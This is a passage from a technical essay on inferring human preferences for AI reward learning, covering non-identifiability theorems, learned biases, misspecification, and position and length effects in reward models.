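They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows π, including what the woman would do in situations that have never come up, so any remaining difficulty can't be due to a lack of data.

For simplicity, we can assume she always orders salad in the morning and a burger at noon. The reward can be anything, such as one that gives soup a 1 and everything else a 0. A chooser model that returns "salad in the morning, burger at noon" whatever reward it receives will match her choices exactly when given the soup reward. The same construction works for every reward and every policy, which completes the proof.

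Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it matters to a system that has to act for her. Its regret is again how far it falls short of the best possible total reward. If nothing limits what her reward might be, then for any plan the system follows,

largest regret the plan could have ≥ ½ × largest regret that any plan could have.

This bound comes from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The argument for it uses the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst totals, and the reverse of that reward, in which every number changes sign. A plan's regret is (best − plan) under the reward and (plan − worst) under its reverse. These add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half the gap or more. If salad is worth 1 and a burger −1, or the other way round, always ordering salad has a regret of either 0 or 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret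 of 1 in both cases, and no plan can guarantee less.

### Three degenerate explanations

Among the compatible pairs are three that anyone could write down without thinking about the woman at all.

| Chooser model | Reward | Her mistakes | Lunch to order for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns her policy | 0 for everything | none | anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | none | salad in the morning, burger at noon |
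| Reverse greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | every order | burger in the morning, salad at noon |

The greedy pair is the extreme case of the third answer. It treats every contextual feature that affects a choice as reward-relevant, which brings back Broome's emptiness problem.

A similar trick works for people who choose with some randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. For morning orders split 80 to 20, those logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61, again a difference of 1.39. The rewards in a reward model may therefore only restate how often she chooses each option.

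This is harmless if the system only has to imitate her, and one referee of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* pointed out that existing methods often imitate well enough. It becomes a problem when the system is supposed to correct her mistakes or choose for her in a new way.

### Why simple explanations don't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

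Applying the chooser model to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a few lines of code, so it is within a few lines of the shortest compatible pair.

Suppose her policy takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 100 bits, and an explanation that most people would accept adds 10,000. A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. The degenerate pair would then be 2^9,900 times as probable as the acceptable explanation, and no choice she makes could change those odds.

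The figure of 10,000 bits is the weakest part of the argument, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that an acceptable explanation needs much more information than the policy contains. In support, they point out that such an explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, including why a random number seems to affect prices for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements of what is irrational differ between cultures and individuals, and that some people change their minds after hearing an argument. These points make the conjecture plausible. If it is false, an acceptable explanation might be about as short as the degenerate ones, but it still couldn't be shorter by more than those few lines.

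How much a few lines matter depends on their exact length, because 20 bits already correspond to odds of a million to one. A referee asked for an upper limit on that length and found the result unimpressive without one. The same referee thought the regret bound was too similar to Everitt's to count as new, but considered the failure of simplicity an important finding.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the correct account of the woman's wants and biases could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for that account, and Occam's razor would then select it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations such as applying a chooser model to a reward or changing the reward's sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language,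 so this part of their result remains informal.

If (p, R) is compatible with her policy, so is the pair in which R has the opposite sign and p reverses the sign again. This second pair is also about as simple as the first, since in most programming languages a loop that finds the largest number differs by one character from a loop that finds the smallest. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that she wants her lunch rather than wants to avoid it.

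Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Counting a program's running time still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. If only the reward has to be simple, the method selects a reward of 0 for everything, and if only the chooser model has to be simple, it selects the greedy one. Requiring the two to be equally complex doesn't help either, because the chooser model could ignore the reward on some days and be greedy on the others, with the days divided so as to balance the complexity.

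### Moving a feature without changing a prediction

The same construction applies to any single contextual feature. Let r be a reward that depends on context, and let g be any amount that also depends on the option and the context. Subtract g from the reward, and replace the chooser model p with a rule p′ that adds g to whatever reward it receives before applying p. Then

p′(r − g) = p(r − g + g) = p(r).

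The two explanations predict the same choices in every situation, including those nobody has observed yet. If g is the effect of hunger on the appeal of salad, hunger changes what a person wants under one explanation and distorts what they pick under the other.

As with the bias term for the lunch orders, more data can't separate the two explanations, but it can solve some related problems. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when we know the chooser model, the person's reward may still be uncertain, because an equal penalty for leaving a situation can cancel a bonus for reaching it, after allowing for discounting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that watching the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can remove this uncertainty, except for an unknown constant. Both results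 take the chooser model as fixed, so neither helps an engineer decide whether hunger belongs in it.

Two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour and still lead a helpful system to do very different things. A commenter on the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Her behaviour fits an account that treats the coffee as a bad habit. It also fits one that treats avoiding heroin as the mistake, on the grounds that she would want more of it once she had tried it. In physics, by contrast, theories with identical predictions are interchangeable. The post imagines invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, and an engineer could use that theory to launch a satellite successfully.

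### Learning people's mistakes from data

One reply is that the way real people choose has some structure, so a system might learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She presumably underestimated the work, but a system that attributed her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

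Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They point out that this isn't enough to infer her reward, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome under the reversed reward would plan just as consistently and make the same choices. They therefore either give the system some tasks in which the person's reward is already known or have it start from the assumption that she is close to optimal.

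They simulated six kinds of people crossing grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters who planned like Alice and Beth, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. They also simulated each kind making random errors. The chooser model was a neural network designed to imitate planning. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 grids, then searched for rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour on another 1,000. In the other version, they first trained the network to copy simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit biased behaviour on 8,000 grids.

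Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred, then measuring the true reward this plan earned as a share of the maximum possible. The table averages their results over the six kinds of people.

| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
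| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns with neither kind of help | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases worked better overall than assuming a fixed chooser model in the same kind of network. But for people who made no random errors, an exact planner that learned nothing did even better, although it was wrong about five of the six choosers. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from approximating a planner with a network outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That is a fair reading of the results for people who made no random errors, but for those who did, the exact planner did badly and learning clearly helped.

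The network without either kind of help predicted behaviour best, even though its rewards were almost worthless. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimal. An engineer who selected the model with the best predictions would have picked the one with almost worthless rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this.

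So the results depended on known rewards or a near-optimal start, and choices alone provide neither. Known rewards are easy to find in some settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a tennis server, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. For the lunch orders, somebody would have to know what the woman really wanted on at least some hungry days, which is what is in dispute. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which also discusses learning chooser models from known rewards, says that methods using behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions.

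It is easier to assume that people choose near-optimally, but this assumption is a doubtful guide to which contextual features matter. The woman looks perfectly rational if the reward matches whatever she orders at each hour, so the assumption alone would make the reward depend on her hunger. It would also make the reward depend on the students' social security numbers. The grid experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had already decided that rewards could depend only on the square a person occupied.

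### Which errors do little harm

The chooser model may not need to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from each standard chooser model before a system with unlimited data infers the wrong reward. Their lenient standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and their strict standard requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

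| Assumed chooser model | Errors tolerated by the lenient standard | Errors tolerated by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | any that leave the best action the most frequent | a wrong β |
| Perfect optimality | none | none |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

This favors Boltzmann choice, which is much more forgiving than assuming perfect optimality. But it tolerates only distorting features that are too weak to reverse a choice, and most disputes about context concern features that do reverse one. Suppose salad is better than a burger by 1, and being first on the menu adds 0.5 to either dish's log-odds. The woman then picks salad more often whichever dish is first, so a system that ignores the layout will still rank the lunches correctly. If being first adds 1.5 instead, she picks the burger more often whenever it comes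 first, and a system trained only on those menus will get her preference backwards.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that even a tiny error in either can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose, for example, that a woman values next year's money at 99% of this year's. If someone offers her $1,000 now in return for $1,010.10 next year, she is indifferent and accepts half the time. An analyst who believes that she values next year's money at 98% will calculate that the loan is worth $10.10 to her. Since she seems indifferent, the analyst will conclude that she dislikes borrowing by the same amount. For a loan of $1 million, this one-point error about how she chooses would lead the analyst to infer a dislike of about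 $10,100 that she doesn't have.

The later paper also proves that for any chooser model in which choices change smoothly with the reward, very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. Confusing such rewards often does little harm. Someone who picks salad over a burger 50.1% of the time slightly prefers salad, and at 49.9% she slightly prefers the burger. The distance measure Skalse and Abate use ignores the size of a reward, so it counts these two preferences as complete opposites. But a system that confused them would reduce her reward by only 0.004 per lunch. This is consistent with the more reassuring bounds on the second answer, which measured the size of the error.

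An engineer can also avoid some of these errors by limiting which rewards the system considers. In the loan example, the analyst could rule out a dislike of borrowing and would then see that the discount rate must be wrong. But if the woman does dislike borrowing, the system can no longer learn that. An engineer therefore still has to make assumptions, but Skalse and Abate show which ones most need checking.

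### One bias for many products

The most persuasive argument that choices can reveal a feature's role is based on how many choices the feature affects. The products in the social security number experiment included wine, chocolates and a keyboard, and students who wrote higher numbers tended to bid more for all of them. A single bias that pulls any price towards a number a student has just considered explains this much better than separate changes in her tastes. It would be a strange coincidence if writing 87 separately changed how much she liked wine, chocolate and keyboards.

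With six products, a model in which the number affects each taste separately needs twelve parameters (six ordinary values and six effects), while a model with a shared pull needs only seven (six values and one effect). If both fit the bids equally well, almost any statistical test will favour the shared-pull model. That model can also predict how the number will affect the price of a seventh product.

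This is a good argument for a common cause over six separate changes of taste, but it doesn't show that the cause is a bias. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes a rational buyer who enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard. Her taste also applies to every product, so this model needs the same seven numbers as the bias model and predicts the same bids.

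Effects shared across products are also not always biases. A rude seller would probably reduce what a buyer would pay for wine, chocolates and keyboards alike, and many people think a buyer may reasonably refuse to reward rudeness. A large pay rise might increase what the buyer would pay for all three, and hardly anyone would call that a bias.

A better test, which Armstrong considers, would give the buyer some control over the number she hears. Someone who enjoys naming prices near recent numbers should ask for a low one, so that she can enjoy doing so and pay less. Someone with a bias might ask for the price she already had in mind, to cancel the effect, or pick a number at random because she thinks it is irrelevant. If most buyers did either of the last two, the general taste would look much less likely.

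Armstrong replies that a defender of the rational buyer could add another taste, for requesting numbers close to what she thinks the product is worth. This sounds ridiculous only because we already assume that people want money for the many things it can buy, and that they either notice the bias or think the number doesn't matter. As he says, these assumptions are true of people, but the bids don't establish them.

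So the theorem shows that the shared-bias argument fails if we rely on choices alone. The argument can still work if we also accept, as nearly everyone does, that people rarely care about numbers for their own sake.

The common cause is also useful in practice, because a single judgement about the number's role then applies to every product, including those nobody has tested.

Psychology can link more of these effects to a common cause. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, propose that an option reminds people of similar past experiences, which set an anchor for its value, and that surprising prices or qualities then lead to large adjustments. They use this mechanism to explain several puzzles, including why people will pay different amounts for the same thing in different contexts. If memory research independently supports the mechanism, an engineer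 has a reason to put all these effects in the chooser model together. But doing so still requires someone to decide that a value shaped by memory isn't simply the person's value.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what people do, and two people can do the same thing for different reasons. In an example from the appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Alice plays poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand than hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

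Alice may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but her call fits both. We could tell which one she has if we could read the program she runs. She wants the money if the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and she wants Bob if the program estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

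The program helps only if we know what its parts represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain doesn't label its variables at all. We therefore need a further assumption to use evidence about how people represent a situation, and we also need one to use their stated judgements. Chapman and Johnson (2002) say the influence of uninformative numbers is clearly a bias, and appeal to what respondents report about the numbers. But a report is also a choice, as Bernheim and Rangel objected, so reports are evidence about the reward only if we assume they are related to what people want.

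The theorem leaves open how strong such assumptions have to be. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. One way to look for them is to build simple irrational agents whose preferences we know. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) suggests an agent with three different rankings of outcomes. It takes an action if at least two of the rankings put that action's outcome first, and otherwise acts at random. Its choices can be circular, so no single ranking describes them. But if all three rankings put X above Y, a system acting for the agent surely shouldn't bring about Y when it could bring about X. A learning method that fails this modest test is unlikely to do better with people.

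A practical test for human choices would use tasks in which money fixes the reward, like the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used. Researchers could vary defaults, deadlines and the order of the options, and let a system learn from some of the tasks how these features distort people's choices. They would then hide the payments in other tasks and have the system infer them. If it succeeded, engineers could measure many distorting features once and correct for them elsewhere. Shah and colleagues suspect that people have different biases in different kinds of task, in which case engineers would have to measure the distortions again for each kind. Neither result would settle what to do about the rude seller, because paying people a fixed amount for each correct choice already assumes that rudeness doesn't count.

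## How many contextual features to include

Even an engineer who knew what role every contextual feature plays would have to decide how many to use. A lunch-ordering system could consider the hour, the weather, the queue and what the woman ate yesterday, and each might explain some of her orders. But the system would have to find out each one before ordering, and each can mislead it if that feature happened to coincide with something else in the data.

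### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues express the first of these costs as a bound on the reward model's error. Write Δ for how much better one reply is than another, averaged over the contexts z that the prompt leaves open, Δ_z for the same difference in context z, and p(z) for that context's probability. With hats for the model's estimates,

Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z and Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z.

Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ̂_z. The error splits into two parts:

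Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z)).

Since the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first term is the error in predicting the preference once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, which has more weight when the model predicts a strong preference.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the woman is ordering at noon, but the system estimates 50%. It also estimates the salad's lead as +1.2 in the morning and −1.0 at noon, but the true values are +1.39 and −1.39. The true average lead is −0.56 and the estimate is +0.10, so the system orders the wrong lunch. The error is 0.66. The bound is 0.77, of which 0.44 comes from misjudging the hour and 0.33 from misestimating the leads.

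If a model uses no context, there is no context to infer, so the second term is zero and all the error comes from predicting a preference from the prompt alone. At the other extreme, the context could specify the preferred reply. Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as finding the best reply.

Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the error shifts smoothly from one term to the other between these extremes. Their tests with criteria, scenarios and user profiles, listed here from most specific to most general, give this some support. Their trained reward model was most accurate with criteria, followed by scenarios and then profiles, and seven of the other eight models showed the same order. The exception, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model, did slightly better with profiles than with scenarios.

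This supports only half of the conjecture, because the models received the true context and did not have to guess it. The profile labels may also be harder to predict because GPT-4 Turbo produced them while playing a user, without the checks that the researchers applied to the criteria and scenarios.

Profiles are vague, but they are easier to guess than the criterion for a single prompt. Every choice a person makes is evidence about her profile, whereas knowing the criterion for one prompt helps little in guessing the next. A profile inferred from eight earlier choices gave the trained model 61% of the improvement that the true profile brings, and one inferred from 32 choices gave 85%. Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 choices recover most of the benefit. Without a profile, the model matched only 31% and 37% of the answers of two of the five imaginary users, because they often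 disagreed with its default assumptions. Profiles inferred from two choices raised these figures to 56% and 51%. For another user, 32 choices raised the figure only from 53% to about 61%.

If a system has to guess the context, a few features that apply to many choices are likely to be more useful than many narrow ones.

### Leaving out the order of the options

The bound assumes that every context belongs in the reward. Leaving out a feature that distorts people's choices causes a different kind of error, because the distortion then looks like a preference.

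Suppose that coming first on the menu adds 1 to a dish's log-odds, and that dish A comes first on 80% of the menus. The woman likes A and B equally. She picks A 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, so overall she picks it with probability

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 ≈ 0.639.

A reward model that ignores the order gives A a lead of ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57, when the true lead is 0.

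The remedy is to include position when fitting the model and hold it fixed when scoring the dishes. The engineer fits

log-odds of A = r(A) − r(B) + b × position,

where position is +1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. The shares of 73% and 27% then give a reward difference of 0 and a b of 1. When the system compares the dishes, it sets position to 0, as if neither came first, and uses only the rewards. Statisticians have had models with an order term since the 1970s, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses one to estimate where in a chatbot's answer people prefer to see an advertisement.

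This works only if the order varies. If A always came first, an engineer could estimate only the sum of A's lead and b. *DIAL* (2026) makes the more general point that whether an engineer can separate order effects from scores depends on which comparisons the data contain.

Shuffling the menus would also bring the false lead back to 0, but it doesn't remove every effect of the order. Suppose A really is better by 1 and each dish comes first half the time. The woman picks A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which looks like a lead of only 0.80. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for nearly equal options the apparent lead shrinks by a factor of about

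1 − D²,

where D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good options minus the chance of picking the second. Someone who takes the first option 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so her preferences look only 36% as strong as they are.

If all the choices come from one person, leaving out a contextual feature shrinks her estimated rewards but mostly preserves their order. The omission matters more when an engineer combines several judges and gives the most weight to the decisive ones. Liu and colleagues examined 65,208 verdicts by language models judging other models' answers. One judge picked whichever answer came first in over 99% of the cases where it saw the same pair in both orders. Adding a position term for each judge reduced the average prediction error on new comparisons by 14–23%, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, it also changed which judges looked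 least sensitive to quality. On one of those three, it moved GPT-4 above an early version of Claude, which matched the result of 1,689 human votes.

People are much less prone to position bias than language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a difference of 5.1% between the two positions among its human annotators, and cites a range of 25% to 75% for language-model judges. Randomizing the order also limits the effect of a slightly wrong correction for position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* uses a design in which an error in the position term changes each item's score by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

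Some distorting features are harder to correct for than position. Liu and colleagues give the example of judges who may favour or disfavour models from their own family. Suppose two families each have one judge and one competing model, and both judges split their verdicts evenly between the models. The models may be equally good. Or the first model may be better by 1, while its own family's judge is biased against it and the second family's judge is biased in favour of the second model, each by exactly enough to hide the difference. More verdicts from these judges would never distinguish the two cases, but verdicts from a third family's judge could.

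### Rewards with too many features

Leaving features out is risky, but so is including every measurable feature and relying on training to pick out the relevant ones, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They simulated three robot tasks with known rewards, used those rewards to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task, and fitted a reward model to the comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

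| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted comparisons well, but the robots trained on them did the task badly. Training had succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, because each of these robots scored higher on it than the robot that did the task well.

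The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The speed of its joints wasn't part of the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so speed got a small positive weight in the learned reward. Even a small weight can cause this behavior. For example, if speeds in the data range from 0 to 2 and the weight is 0.05, speed adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and the mistake hardly affects any comparison. But a robot that learns to spin at a speed of 100 earns 5 from spinning alone. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features, performance improved drastically, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number left in.

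The feeding robot tried to carry the spoon behind the patient's head. In the data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the learned reward favoured moving it further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth. Using fewer features would not have prevented this error, because the spoon's position is clearly relevant to feeding and the data didn't show what happens when the spoon is behind the head.

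The same experiments show that including the right features matters more than how many there are. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had information about the food on the spoon, and 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. In the itch-scratching task, more data or a larger network helped little, but adding one input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion improved performance greatly.

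### Features that occur together

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse such failures as problems of cause and effect. Learning how each feature of a reply affects people's preferences requires data in which every combination of features occurs at least sometimes. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so ordinary data provide little evidence about whether people would like an answer that is both complete and short.

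They tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores replies for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and built training sets that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. They then tested each reward model on new examples with the same correlation as its training set, and on examples where a high score on one tended to go with a low score on the other.

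| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An engineer who tested only on data like the training data would see a loss of 1.7 percentage points between the first row and the last, but the loss on unfamiliar examples is 6.7 points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

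The user's purpose causes a similar problem, although most people would agree that it belongs in the reward. People who want help write different prompts from people who are testing whether a chatbot will say something harmful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with the HH-RLHF data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave three reward model designs the purpose behind each judgement as an input. When each purpose always came with the same type of prompt in training, all three designs scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, such as a judgement of how helpful a reply to a harmful prompt was. Adding a feature to the inputs therefore achieves little if it never varies independently of the other inputs in the training data.

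Accuracy on the mismatched cases rose as the training data included more of them. The best of the three designs used a second network to predict the purpose from the reward model's internal summary of the text, and training discouraged summaries that made this prediction easy. This design helped most when mismatched cases were scarce, but it still needed some. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying one feature at a time when collecting data.

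### Length and style

Length is the best-studied feature of this kind in chatbots' replies. If the option is "an answer to the question", its length is a contextual feature, just as taste was for a box of chocolates. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and a standard reward model's scores.

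Chatbot leaderboards now treat an answer's length much like an option's position on a menu. The operators of Chatbot Arena fit a Bradley-Terry model that includes differences in length and formatting between answers, then rank the chatbots without those terms. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes this as asking what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to votes on a French site. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length at 0.17 in its first round of votes and 0.39 in its second, while Chatbot Arena published an estimate of 0.25 in 2024. The 95% intervals for both rounds include 0.25, so the effect may not have changed, but the first interval also includes zero.

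The adjustment is harder to justify for length than for position, because length can be part of what people want. For example, a recipe is worse if it leaves out the oven temperature to be shorter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length also depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story.

Completely removing the effect of length can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of doing this lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some models trained not to favour long answers had come to favour short ones, scoring short wrong answers above correct ones. *CoLD* (2025) describes a less drastic method, which separates length from quality and then recombines them in proportions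 that depend on the query.

To find out how much of the effect people share, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing little else. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases on average. The features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' (+0.36).

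The training data partly explain the gap. When only one of two replies used a list, annotators picked that reply 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. People shown the same content with and without jargon liked the jargon less than the training data suggest, perhaps because a reply with jargon in ordinary data can also come from someone who knows the subject.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra examples in which the exaggerated version always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so training against these features moved the models further from people's choices. If those choices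 are the standard, an engineer should remove only the part of an effect that people don't share. Someone who thinks people are wrong to like flattery could still call the sycophancy result an improvement.

### Ways to select features

The simplest way to select features is by hand. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) corrects for features that the engineer already knows are irrelevant, such as position. This works well for a short list of obvious cases. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) argues that most such methods handle only one bias at a time, and only if someone has already noticed it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one spurious feature can also redirect training towards others correlated with it.

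An engineer could instead keep whichever features improve predictions on held-out choices. This method catches effects nobody thought of, and would have caught the position effect among Liu and colleagues' judges. But accuracy on held-out choices is a poor guide to how a system will behave. When Tien and colleagues added errors to their simulated preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Held-out data share the accidental correlations of the training data, so a model that relies on those correlations still predicts held-out choices accurately.

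Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features matter, protects a reward model against learning many small coincidences in the data. Researchers apply it both to what people want and to what distorts their choices. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) assumes that most annotators have no position bias and looks for the few who do. *SparseRM* (2025) builds the reward from a small number of features inside a language model. For a test of truthfulness, its ten most prominent features include one for untrue remarks and one for jokes and pranks. Untruthfulness is an obvious reason to prefer one answer to another, but joking may only have been correlated with false answers in the data. Sparsity makes the list of features short enough for a person to read, but it doesn't show which features reflect what people want.

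A language model can help sort the features that should matter from those that shouldn't. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model writes better and worse versions of answers along the attributes that should matter, and neutral versions that differ only in attributes that shouldn't. The reward model learns from both. This is convenient, but it leaves the normative assumption to the language model, as Horter and colleagues left it to their bias judge. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. GPT-4o names each feature, and the researchers call it positive if it correlates with people's preferences. By that rule, length would count as positive wherever people tend to pick longer answers.

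The last method looks for effects that stay the same when the setting changes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, collected four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts and trained a program to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from an answer. What the four answers have in common presumably comes from the prompt, while differences in style tend to cancel out. The program reconstructed the summary better from a good answer than from a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases. Using the reconstruction score in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.2% to 86.8%.

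The method has trouble with answers that refuse a dangerous request, because they look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the score when it counts too strongly against the answer people chose. This is sensible, but it means the method follows human choices rather than the stability test where the two conflict most.

A feature's effect on choices can be stable across contexts without reflecting what people want, and it can vary even when people care about the feature. People might be equally prone to take the first option on every menu, but that wouldn't show that they want to. The best length for an answer varies by task, yet people still want answers of the right length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward that stays almost constant as answers to mathematical problems get longer. That is plausible for mathematics,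 where an answer is right or wrong, but the same result would be a fault in a reward model for stories.

I expect a combination of these methods to work best. Held-out prediction can find candidate features, sparsity can shorten the list, and a person or a language model can decide what each remaining feature is for.

### Where a useful feature belongs

Better prediction can't replace that last decision. In the menu example, adding position to the model reduces its average prediction error from 0.65 to 0.58. But as with the lunch orders, a bias term and a change in the reward predict the choices equally well, so the engineer learns only that position belongs somewhere in the model. Similarly, the position term improved Liu and colleagues' predictions more than any other term, but they set it to zero when comparing the models' quality.

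Researchers could test where a feature belongs with an experiment based on Bernheim and Rangel's distinction between the act of choosing and the experience that follows. For the lunch orders, they could ask the woman to order at random times for meals at other random times, so that her hunger when ordering varies independently of her hunger when eating. The table shows how often she would pick the salad under each explanation.

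| Hungry when ordering | Hungry when eating | If hunger at the meal changes what she wants | If hunger when ordering sways her pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% |

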